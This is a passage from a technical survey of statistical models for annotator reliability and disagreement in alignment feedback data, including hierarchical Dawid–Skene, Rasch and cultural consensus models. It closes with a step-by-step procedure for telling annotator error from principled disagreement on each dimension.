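$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{jd}) = \mu_d + a_j + b_{jd} \qquad a_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_a^2) \qquad b_{jd} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

This is the earlier model of individual answers without its term for how easy each item is. Here $p_{jd}$ is annotator $j$'s accuracy on dimension $d$, and its logit is the same log-odds as the voting weights above. As before, $\mu_d$ is the typical level on the dimension, $a_j$ is the annotator's general ability, and $b_{jd}$ is how far the annotator departs from that ability on this dimension. For the three annotators above, the terms are:

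| | $\mu_d$, both dimensions | $a_j$ | $b_{jd}$, helpfulness | $b_{jd}$, faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| B | 1.15 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.15 | 0.15 | −0.90 | 0.90 |

A's logit on helpfulness is 1.15 + 0.15 + 0.90 = 2.20, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The annotators' general abilities are close together, and A's and C's are equal, so nearly all the useful information is in the last two columns.

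The variance $\sigma_b^2$ determines how much the dimensions share. If it is zero, every $b_{jd}$ is zero and each annotator has one general ability. This is still slightly better than a plain average, because $\mu_d$ allows a dimension to be harder for everyone. If $\sigma_b^2$ is very large, the model estimates an annotator's ability on each dimension separately, so their helpfulness labels don't affect the estimate for faithfulness. At intermediate values, the dimensions share some information. The model can estimate the variance from all the annotators at once, so it doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

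On the accuracy scale, the result is roughly a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} \approx w \times \text{measured accuracy} + (1-w) \times \text{predicted accuracy} \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

The predicted accuracy comes from $\mu_d$ and $a_j$. The true spread of annotators' accuracies around their predictions is $\sigma$, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is $s$. Suppose the prediction is 75 percent, the spread is 5 points, and the annotator gets 17 of 20 faithfulness items right. The weight on the measured 85 percent is 0.21, so the estimate is 77 percent. If the annotator got 170 of 200 right, the weight would be 0.73 and the estimate 82 percent.

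### How many labels separate estimates need

An annotator with a true accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/n}$ after $n$ gold items, which is about 0.10 with 20 labels and 0.03 with 200. If accuracies on a dimension typically depart from the prediction by 0.05, it takes 75 labels for sampling error to fall to the same size. With fewer labels, a separate estimate is usually further from the truth than the prediction it replaces. The table gives the typical error of each method, assuming that the project knows the annotator's general level and the true spread:

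| Gold labels on the dimension | Separate estimate | One general reliability | Partial pooling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 75 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

A larger interaction changes the arithmetic quickly. If the spread were 0.10, separate estimates would beat a general reliability from about 19 labels.

Noisy estimates also make the labels worse. If three annotators are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. On a test of 20 items, they might get 18, 14 and 14 right, since an annotator this accurate scores 18 or more about one time in eleven. Weights based on these scores would let the lucky annotator outvote the other two, and accuracy would fall to 75 percent.

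Without gold items, estimating an annotator's accuracy takes more labels because the answers used for comparison are uncertain. Suppose each item also has labels from three other annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time, so their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.75 would then match the majority on 70 percent of items. Estimating that annotator's accuracy from the match rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 131 labels, compared with 75 when gold items are available, even if the project knows how accurate the majority is.

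MultiPref's 227 annotators supplied 41,844 annotations, or about 184 per person on each dimension. In the version that Kaufmann and colleagues used, 26 percent of overall preferences were ties, which a model of two-way choices can't use. If ties were equally common on each dimension, the average annotator would have about 136 usable labels per dimension, just over the 131 in the example.

But few annotators label close to the average number of pairs. One of Pan and colleagues' analyses required 50 annotations per person to fit a model and 10 more to test it, and only 80 people had enough. If the rest fell short because they had labeled fewer than 60 pairs, those 80 people did about four fifths of all the labeling. Separate estimates may be feasible for them, but most of the others need partial pooling.

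### The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model

The formula for partial pooling uses a single accuracy, but harm labels call for a whole confusion matrix. The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model applies partial pooling to each entry of the matrix. In the notation of Pullin and colleagues, slightly changed, each annotator has a score $g_{jkl}$ for giving label $l$ to an item of true class $k$:

$$g_{jkl} \sim \mathcal{N}(m_{kl},\, s_{kl}^2) \qquad\qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{e^{g_{jkl}}}{\sum_h e^{g_{jkh}}}$$

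The second formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The mean $m_{kl}$ and spread $s_{kl}$ describe the population of annotators, and the model estimates them along with the other parameters. An annotator with three labels gets a matrix close to the typical one, while an annotator with 3,000 labels gets a matrix based almost entirely on their own labels.

This model shares information between annotators within one dimension. To also share information between each annotator's dimensions, a project can give the scores the same structure as before, $g_{jdkl} = m_{dkl} + a_{jkl} + b_{jdkl}$. The model may then estimate that an annotator who misses many harmful responses is also likely to miss unfaithful ones, but it can learn that they don't.

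Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested how much annotators should share. They compared one confusion matrix for everyone, a separate matrix for each annotator, and the hierarchical model on four language datasets. Each cell below gives the share of items on which the inferred label matched the gold label, followed by a score for predicting held-out labels, where a figure closer to zero is better:

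| Dataset | One matrix for everyone | Separate matrices | Partial pooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word senses | 0.99; −0.75 | 0.99; −1.19 | 0.99; −0.63 |
| Entailment | 0.89; −5.93 | 0.92; −4.98 | 0.93; −4.71 |
| Order of events | 0.94; −5.84 | 0.94; −2.61 | 0.94; −2.62 |
| Phrase Detectives | 0.87; −4.67 | 0.94; −2.99 | 0.89; −3.02 |

In the word-sense dataset, nearly all the annotators were more than 95 percent accurate, so there was little difference to model. Separate matrices fitted noise and predicted new labels worse than a single shared matrix. Partial pooling predicted best on both this dataset and the entailment dataset.

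The hierarchical model did worse than separate matrices on Phrase Detectives, whose labels come from an online game. A few excellent players did most of the labeling, alongside many much weaker players. Players labeled 147 items on average, but the median was 13. Paun and colleagues think the model did worse because it assumes a single population with one typical skill level. They suggest a prior with more than one peak. A project that knows the groups in advance can more simply give each group its own average, for example by separating the experts from the regular workers in MultiPref.

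None of the four datasets includes annotators' judgments on several dimensions, so the results support partial pooling between annotators but only suggest that it would work between dimensions.

### Annotators who specialize

Another way to reduce the data needed is to assume that annotators come in a few types. In *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (2020), each worker and each task has a type. A worker is right with probability $p$ when the two types match and with a lower probability $q$, of at least one half, when they don't. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, a matching worker's vote should count 5.4 times as much as a non-matching worker's.

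*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) allows a different accuracy for each pairing of worker type and task type. If the task types are the dimensions, modeling 60 annotators individually on three dimensions would require 180 accuracies. Grouping the annotators into four types would require only 12, plus each annotator's type.

The method for known task types starts by giving a random subset of tasks to every worker. It groups workers whose answers often match, since workers with the same strengths should agree more than workers with different ones. It then checks how consistently each group answers each type of task. If a group splits almost evenly on a type, its members are probably guessing, so the method ignores their answers on that type. Like other methods based on agreement, this step fails if a group's members misread a task in the same way.

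Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk with pictures of athletes from four sports and films from four genres. Workers' accuracy varied widely by type, and the method inferred labels more accurately than existing methods, most of which assume a fixed ranking of workers. The experiment shows that some workers specialize when tasks call for different knowledge. It is weaker evidence that annotators fall into distinct types across alignment dimensions, because knowing baseball but not soccer is different from judging helpfulness well but faithfulness badly.

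Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023) show why one weight per worker can fail in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*. In their extreme case, every worker is right 75 percent of the time on one type of task and 25 percent of the time on the other. No single set of weights works for both types, however many workers the project adds. This could happen in alignment feedback if all the annotators misread a dimension. If they are all better than chance on both types, adding annotators still makes a single set of weights more accurate, but more slowly than it would with separate sets.

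The researchers also split tasks into easy and hard groups and ran three existing algorithms on each group separately. This lowered the error rate in nine of twelve comparisons across four datasets and raised it in the other three. But on two of those datasets, they filled in missing answers by simulating workers whose accuracy differed between easy and hard tasks, which favors their method.

The gains look more modest when we compare the best results on the two fully real datasets. On photographs of birds, the lowest error fell from 17.6 to 11.1 percent, or from 19 wrong labels to 12. On judgments of search results, it fell only from 30.8 to 30.6 percent, and one of the three algorithms seems to have become ten points worse (the table lists that change as zero, so it must contain a misprint). Splitting the data helps when workers really differ between the parts, but the choice of algorithm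 can matter as much.

### Annotators who mix the dimensions

The models so far assume that a faithfulness label depends only on how faithful the response is. Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*, drop this assumption for numerical ratings. If the vector $t_i$ contains item $i$'s true scores on every dimension, annotator $j$'s ratings are:

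$$y_{ij} = F_j\, t_i + \text{noise}$$

The matrix $F_j$ has a row for each dimension the annotator rates and a column for each true dimension. Suppose an annotator's row for faithfulness has a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on faithfulness. A response with true scores of 5 for helpfulness and 2 for faithfulness would get an expected faithfulness rating of 3.2. The matrix can represent halo error in which a real strength on one dimension raises the rating on another, but not halo error from a mistaken first impression, which has no connection to the true scores.

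The model predicts the true scores from features of the item, such as a numerical summary of its text, and estimates the scores and the matrices together with an EM algorithm. Each annotator's noise has the same variance on every dimension, so differences in reliability between dimensions have to appear as larger or smaller weights in $F_j$.

On simulated data generated from the joint model itself, the joint model did better than a version that treats each dimension separately. Results with real annotators were mixed. When people rated the saturation and brightness of colored images, the joint model estimated saturation better and brightness worse. Saturated colors look brighter, so the brightness ratings contained more information about saturation than the saturation ratings did about brightness. For emotions in news headlines, the joint model was better on anger, disgust, fear, joy and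 sadness, and worse on surprise and on how positive the headline was.

A more basic difficulty is that the ratings don't fully determine the dimensions. Someone could replace "faithfulness" with a blend of faithfulness and helpfulness, adjust every annotator's matrix to match, and fit the ratings equally well. Ramakrishna and colleagues matched estimated dimensions to real ones by hand where necessary and left the rest of the problem to later work. For alignment labels, gold items on each dimension would be the natural way to fix what each column means. With three dimensions, each annotator's matrix also has nine weights, so it suits projects with many ratings per person and clear signs that annotators mix the dimensions.

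### Strict raters and the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in how strictly they mark. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this form for ratings from 1 to 5:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the response, $\rho_j$ is the annotator's strictness, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score high on the dimension, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. An annotator who is one unit stricter than another has 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores.

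This basic form has no interaction term, so it assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict on every dimension and that a response has the same underlying quality on all of them. A project can add a term for each pairing of annotator and dimension, but that term would still measure strictness. The model also assumes that all annotators distinguish good responses from bad ones equally well. It is useful for adjusting scores before comparing them, but it doesn't estimate which annotators are right more often.

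Its errors can still reveal an interaction. Cong and colleagues fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people, and separately to ratings by 17 language models. They called a summary hard to judge on a dimension if its ratings differed from the model's predictions by more than the panel's median. For the language models, 75 percent of summaries were hard to judge on consistency with the source (faithfulness) and 35 percent on coherence. For people, the figures were 51 and 57 percent.

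Part of this may come from the summaries rather than the annotators. A fluent but unfaithful summary can't be described by a single level of quality, so even perfect raters would depart from the model's predictions. But the people and the language models rated the same summaries, so differences between summaries alone don't readily explain why the pattern reversed.

### Choosing between the models

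Partial pooling is the safest starting point for a project with at least two dimensions and a few dozen annotators, because its estimate of $\sigma_b$ helps show how much the dimensions should share. At an accuracy of 75 percent, a $\sigma_b$ of 0.27 corresponds to a spread of about 5 percentage points. With only four or five annotators, the data provide little information about $\sigma_b$, and the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The same choice arises with language-model judges, where the BT-σ model can use one parameter per judge or several.

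Partial pooling takes more care to fit than the ordinary Dawid–Skene model. Paun and colleagues used a Bayesian sampler, which also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. They found it essential to write each annotator's departure from the average as the spread times a standard normal variable, because the sampler otherwise works poorly when data are sparse. They also used a small sample of gold items, such as five per class, to make sure the classes hadn't swapped.

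Held-out labels allow an easy first comparison of the competing models. The project hides a fifth of each annotator's labels on each dimension, fits the models to the rest, and compares the probabilities they assign to the hidden labels. If the model with separate reliabilities predicts worse than the model with a single reliability per annotator, it is probably fitting noise.

Good predictions don't guarantee correct labels, though. On Phrase Detectives, separate matrices and partial pooling scored almost the same on held-out labels (−2.99 and −3.02), but their accuracy against gold labels differed by five points. The held-out test excluded players with very few labels, which may partly explain why the gap appeared in accuracy but not in the held-out scores. On word senses, the held-out scores differed greatly but accuracy was the same.

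Posterior predictive checks can show what a model has missed. For example, comparing unanimous items in simulated and real labels can reveal shared errors. To check for an interaction, the project can subtract each annotator's rate of agreement with colleagues on faithfulness from their rate on helpfulness, then measure how much the difference varies between annotators. If people agree about 65 percent of the time and each labels 200 items per dimension, chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points in the real labels but 5 in labels simulated from a model with one reliability per annotator, that model doesn't account for all the variation.

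Fit has to be checked for each dimension, because good overall fit can hide problems in individual dimensions. When Cong and colleagues fit their model to the language models' ratings, the standardized errors had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.03, very close to the 0 and 1 expected of a good model. The gap between consistency and coherence appeared only when they separated the dimensions.

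Gold items are the only direct test of whether the labels have improved, and a project can use them sparingly. In the example of A, B and C, the separate and averaged rules disagree on 15 percent of items, so only about 30 of 200 random gold items could distinguish them. A project needs fewer expert labels if it first runs both rules on the unchecked data, then asks experts to settle a random sample of the items where the results differ. The separate rule should be right on about 22 of 30 such items. If the rules were equally good, it would do at least that well less than 1 percent of the time.

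## Telling annotator error from systematic disagreement

The models so far assume that each item has one true class and that any other label is an error. Suppose ten annotators check 100 responses for harm. They agree on 80, calling 60 safe and 20 harmful. On the other 20, the same seven annotators always say "safe" and the same three always say "harmful".

A latent-class model with one accuracy per annotator will label the disputed responses safe, as the seven annotators do. The other three match the majority on 80 of 100 responses, so their estimated accuracy is about 0.8, while the estimate for the seven is close to 1. Even if a prior lowers the estimate for the seven to 0.9, the ten votes together give odds of $9^7/4^3$, or about 75,000 to 1, that a disputed response is safe.

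That certainty depends on assuming that annotators make mistakes independently, which these labels contradict. If three people each erred independently on a fifth of 100 responses, we would expect all three to err on the same response less than once, and at least one to err on about 49 responses. Here they dissent together on 20 responses and never separately, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

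The three annotators may have misread the guidelines in the same way. They may know that a phrase is a slur or that a dose is dangerous when the others don't. Or they may see the same risk as everyone else but have a lower threshold for flagging it. Each of these would produce the same labels, so the project team needs other information, starting with what it wanted the annotators to do.

### Three accounts of the annotator's job

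Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In one, extension, they answer as the system's designers would if they had the time. Designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for applicants on one screening test.

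When annotations serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Coyne's main example is Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

When annotators have authority over a question, their decision settles it, as in a small legislature. A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions.

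The accounts give different verdicts on the three dissenters:

| Account | Are the three mistaken? | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Yes, if the designers would say "safe" | The designers' answer | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes, if the responses are in fact safe | The best estimate of the fact | Accuracy on gold items settled by experts |
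| Evidence about a community | No, if they honestly report their own view | 30 percent say "harmful" | Whether the sample is representative |
| Authority | No, the others outvoted them | The result of a fair procedure | Whether the sample and procedure are fair |

Estimating an annotator's accuracy, as Dawid–Skene does, makes sense only when there is a right answer, whether set by the designers or determined by the facts. An annotator who gives a personal view as one member of a community, or casts a vote, can be careless but can't be inaccurate in this sense.

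Some combinations of these accounts are inconsistent. A company can't credibly claim that its annotators decide on the public's behalf while dismissing those who disagree with its staff. Evidence and authority can be combined, though. People obey a jury partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because its members are chosen at random from the public. Coyne also criticizes instructions that don't specify the annotator's role. An annotator told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may answer for the company, for the public or for themselves. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains low agreement between annotators, but this explanation, though plausible, is untested.

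### Which questions have a right answer

Many people would say that questions about faithfulness have correct answers and questions about harmlessness don't. Easy cases support this view. Anyone can check whether a summary changed a date, while people from different backgrounds will disagree about whether a joke that mocks a religion is harmful.

Some cases are harder to classify as error or disagreement. Suppose a source gives Abraham Lincoln's birth year as 1890, an obvious misprint, and the summary gives 1809. The summary contradicts the text but reports what the source's writer meant. A student would want the correction, but an archivist cataloguing misprints would not. Or suppose a reporter writes that sales rose after an advertising campaign, and the summary says that the campaign raised sales. A strict reader would call this unfaithful, while another would answer that the reporter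 plainly implied it. A written rule can settle both cases, but somebody has to choose the rule, because the source doesn't determine it.

Judgments of harmlessness often depend on facts. Advice to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner is dangerous whatever anyone's values are, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Other harm labels depend on both facts and values. Whether to explain how to pick a lock depends partly on how many burglars would learn something from the answer, a factual question that nobody has answered well. It also depends on how much burglary is worth tolerating to help people locked out of their homes.

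Coyne's recommendations therefore depend on the question rather than the dimension. Coyne would treat labels as evidence about facts for medication doses and as evidence about a community for offensive language. For political controversy, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election, Coyne would treat them as authority, even when there is a fact about who won. For style, Coyne favors extension, since the product belongs to the designers. That seems to give the designers too much say over whether a response helped. The person who asked usually knows better, so most helpfulness labels are more useful as evidence about users. Some parts of helpfulness, such as whether code runs, have plain right answers.

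*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about where real mistakes occur. The researchers scored the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with eight leading reward models. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their answers. Where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the researchers attributed 64 percent of cases to mislabeling. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, mislabeling accounted for only 2 percent. The main causes were different thresholds (37 percent), different criteria (29 percent) and requests whose best answer depends on taste (28 percent).

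The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the causes by hand. Pairs on which everyone opposes the original label are also bound to include many mistakes. Still, the contrast suggests treating cases where one label contradicts a consensus differently from cases where a panel splits seven to three.

### A test for a single answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture, because they know neither the right answers nor which informants are knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates the answers and each informant's knowledge from the pattern of agreement among informants. It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently given that key, and that all questions are equally difficult.

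As in MACE, person $j$ either knows the answer, with probability $D_j$ (their competence), or guesses, here evenly among the $L$ options. If $m_{jk}$ is the share of questions on which persons $j$ and $k$ give the same answer, then apart from sampling error:

$$\frac{L\,m_{jk}-1}{L-1} = D_j D_k$$

The left side is agreement corrected for guessing. If the assumptions hold, a single competence value for each person explains the corrected agreement between every pair. Researchers check this with the eigenvalues of the agreement table, which measure the strength of each pattern in it. By convention, the largest should be at least three times the second largest. The theory needs little data when knowledge is widely shared, and Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar domains with as few as four informants.

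However, labels can pass this test even when annotators split completely on the hard items, if the batch contains enough easy ones. In the seven-against-three example, corrected agreement is 1 within each group and 0.6 between the groups. The two largest eigenvalues are 8.4 and 1.6, a ratio of 5.25, so the labels pass as having a single answer key. The ratio would fall below 3 only if the groups disagreed on more than about a third of the responses.

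Running the test on only the 20 disputed responses raises the ratio further, because every label follows the same seven-against-three split. But the three annotators in the minority now have negative competence scores, which the theory doesn't allow. *Physician professionalism*, a study of how different generations of doctors define the term, treats negative scores as a sign of subgroups and accepts them only if fewer than 5 percent of participants have them. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* sets a good example by reporting the eigenvalue ratio, the number of competence scores outside the range from 0 to 1, and how far observed agreement departs from the model's predictions.

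Some versions of the calculation would not give this warning. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten language models. Their formula uses the absolute value of each person's score, so on the disputed responses it would rate the three dissenters as competent as the seven. They do caution that high competence means closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge. They also note that the method can't estimate differences in competence when everyone answers alike.

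A low ratio also doesn't prove that there is more than one correct answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.62 and 2.76 for two groups answering questions about US state capitals, which have one right answer each. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* tells researchers that they can assume more than one correct definition when the ratio is below 3 to 1. Romney and colleagues were more careful, and listed "something else has gone wrong" among the possible explanations for a low ratio.

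### Several answer keys

Later versions of consensus theory allow for more than one answer key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, sort people into groups and estimate a key for each group. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, set out the model. In slightly changed notation, annotator $j$'s rating of item $i$, once rescaled to run from minus to plus infinity, is:

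$$x_{ij} = a_j\,(T_{g(j),i} + \varepsilon_{ij}) + b_j \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ (\lambda_i/E_j)^2\right)$$

Here $g(j)$ is the annotator's group and $T_{g(j),i}$ is that group's answer for the item. Errors grow with the item's difficulty $\lambda_i$ and shrink with the annotator's competence $E_j$. The term $a_j$ is how widely the annotator spreads their ratings across the scale, and $b_j$ is how far they shift them up or down. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the approach to ordered categories, such as scores from 1 to 5.

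A model with two answer keys can fit the ten annotators perfectly, with each one completely reliable by the standard of their own group. This fit does not show that the three have a legitimate standard, just as the figure of 0.8 did not show that they were wrong. Three people who misread the guidelines in the same way would also get their own answer key and a perfect score.

The model also assumes that each person follows one key throughout, but someone may side with one group on offensive jokes and another on misprints, so a project should fit the groups separately for each dimension. Sorting annotators into groups also requires enough labels from each person. If two keys differ on a fifth of the responses, an annotator who labels ten random responses has an 11 percent chance of seeing none of the disputed ones. The project then can't use those labels to infer the annotator's group.

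Gürkan and Suchow point out that the standard model treats every question separately and so works poorly when labels are sparse. Their extension predicts each group's answer from a neural network's numerical summary of the item, which lets a label on one item inform the estimates for similar ones. It predicted consensus better on topics such as perceived risks, leadership and humor, even with sparse data. Preference datasets are also sparse, but nobody appears to have tried the method on them.

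### Demographic groups

A project that records annotators' backgrounds might use those as its groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses on five dimensions, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Different traits predicted the ratings on different dimensions:

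| Dimension | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower than women |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51–60 40.6% lower than younger people |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives 27.9% higher than liberals; Black participants 58% higher than White participants |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black participants 44% higher than White participants |

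The percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, since this kind of regression estimates odds. The table supports looking for groups separately on each dimension, because a split by gender would matter for toxicity but miss the differences on helpfulness.

But these groups don't each have their own set of correct answers, because their members also disagree a great deal with each other. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, such as women and conservatives, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44.

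In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that how much demographic groups help predict ratings depends on the data. Their model predicts each annotator's rating and can use different parts of a neural network for annotators from different backgrounds. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, it beat the alternatives for every demographic group. On a safety dataset, where background barely predicted the ratings, a fine-tuned general language model did better. Each item in that dataset has 123 labels, so a shortage of annotators doesn't explain the weaker result.

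### Strictness as a threshold

The seven annotators and the three might agree about which responses are worse and differ only in how bad a response must be before they call it harmful. The strictness parameter in the many-facet Rasch model represents this kind of threshold, not an error rate.

A difference in threshold can explain only one-sided disagreement. In the example, the three annotators label as harmful every response that the seven do, plus 20 others, which fits a lower threshold. If the three had also passed some responses that the seven flagged, the two groups would be ranking responses differently, and no change in threshold could reconcile them. Even when a difference in threshold fits, the project has to choose its own threshold.

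Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how far a single threshold can be from the whole story. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, from disrespect to calls for genocide. The original scale rested on 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, which gives an idea of the overlap a large crowd needs. The researchers then placed nine language models on the human scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. (The study calls this lower severity, the reverse of everyday usage.)

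The models' thresholds also varied by question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the threshold differed significantly from the model's general strictness. All nine models flagged comments more readily than expected for hate speech overall, but generally less readily for dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. Thresholds also varied with the target of the comment. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general threshold predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These results concern language models, but the same check would work for human annotators who label enough items.

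### Annotators who disagree with themselves

An annotator with a stable standard should give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

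The researchers then split the PluriHarms annotators in half by how consistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts, presumably mostly to "harmful", since their removal raised the average rating. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't have used those traits to screen these people out in advance.

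Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering by consistency also made the panel stricter, so projects that use this filter should check whether they have accidentally changed their safety policy. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether the filter improves a reward model.

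Consistency checks can't settle the seven-against-three case because both groups would pass them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest identifying people who interpret the criteria differently through interviews or statistical tests of whether a question works differently for different groups.

### Who looks unreliable depends on the reference

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compares demographic groups of crowdworkers who scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). One measure shows whether an image is more likely to be unsafe when a group scores it higher. The other shows whether the group's scores separate unsafe images from safe ones.

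To use either measure, the researchers had to decide which images were unsafe. When they used the labels of experts who followed written guidelines, the groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others. When the researchers compared the same ratings with scores from the rest of the crowd instead, the groups of Black raters did worst on both measures.

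Mishra and colleagues suggest that the expert guidelines may cover harms to marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. They didn't test this, but it would explain why Black raters fit the guidelines better than they fit the crowd. They also say that their measures are not meant for excluding groups. A project that dropped its lowest-scoring raters would have removed different people depending on whether it scored them against the guidelines or the crowd, and it might not have noticed that it was making that choice.

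### Excusing bad labels and erasing minorities

Treating disagreement as legitimate can become an excuse for poor work. A vendor whose workers skim the responses can attribute the resulting disagreement to diverse perspectives, and the labels alone won't always be enough to disprove it. The reactor ratings don't express a value that anyone needs to preserve, and neither does a label that marks a mixture of bleach and ammonia as safe, even if the annotator sincerely believes it is.

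Treating disagreement as noise does harm that is harder to see, because it improves the usual statistics. Suppose a latent-class model estimates the accuracy of the seven at 0.99 and of the three at 0.8. Weighting annotators by the log odds of their accuracy gives each of the seven a weight of 4.6 and each of the three a weight of 1.4. If all three and only one of the seven label a new response, and the one disagrees with the three, the one outweighs them combined, whereas a plain majority vote would side with the three. If the project then replaces the three with people who agree with the seven, its agreement figures will improve, and no later analysis of the new labels will reveal the disagreement it removed.

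Ali and colleagues offer some support for keeping disagreement in the data. They fine-tuned models on toxicity ratings merged in several ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for using only unanimous items. But averaging the ratings, which doesn't preserve individual annotators' views, did about as well, at 0.229. The gain over majority voting may therefore come mostly from recording degrees of toxicity, and it doesn't show that the minority was right.

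Error and principled disagreement look different when someone investigates, so neither should be assumed by default. Careless annotators contradict themselves on repeated items. People who misread an instruction usually change their labels once it is clearer. An annotator who knows something the others don't can point to the evidence, and one with a different standard will keep the same answer and can usually state the rule behind it.

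### Deciding dimension by dimension

A project can turn these differences into a procedure and run it separately for each dimension:

1. Divide the dimension into questions that the same kind of authority can settle, such as the designers, the facts or a community.
2. Write down who settles each question before looking at which annotators disagree. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whichever account favors the answer the team already prefers.
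3. Repeat some items to find careless annotators, and check that removing them doesn't shift the average label. If it does, find out why before filtering.
4. Look at the shape of the remaining disagreement. One-sided splits suggest different thresholds, while splits in both directions suggest different criteria.
5. Clarify the instructions and ask both sides again, separately and with reasons, so that the minority doesn't simply give in.
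6. Estimate accuracy only for questions with a right answer. For the others, keep the share of people who gave each label, along with their identifiers.

For faithfulness, most of the work is writing rules for cases like the misprint. Once the rules exist, disagreement that remains after the fifth step usually comes from error or a gap in the rules, and it is reasonable to assume one answer key. For helpfulness, the project should separate checkable requirements from users' preferences and estimate accuracy only on the requirements.

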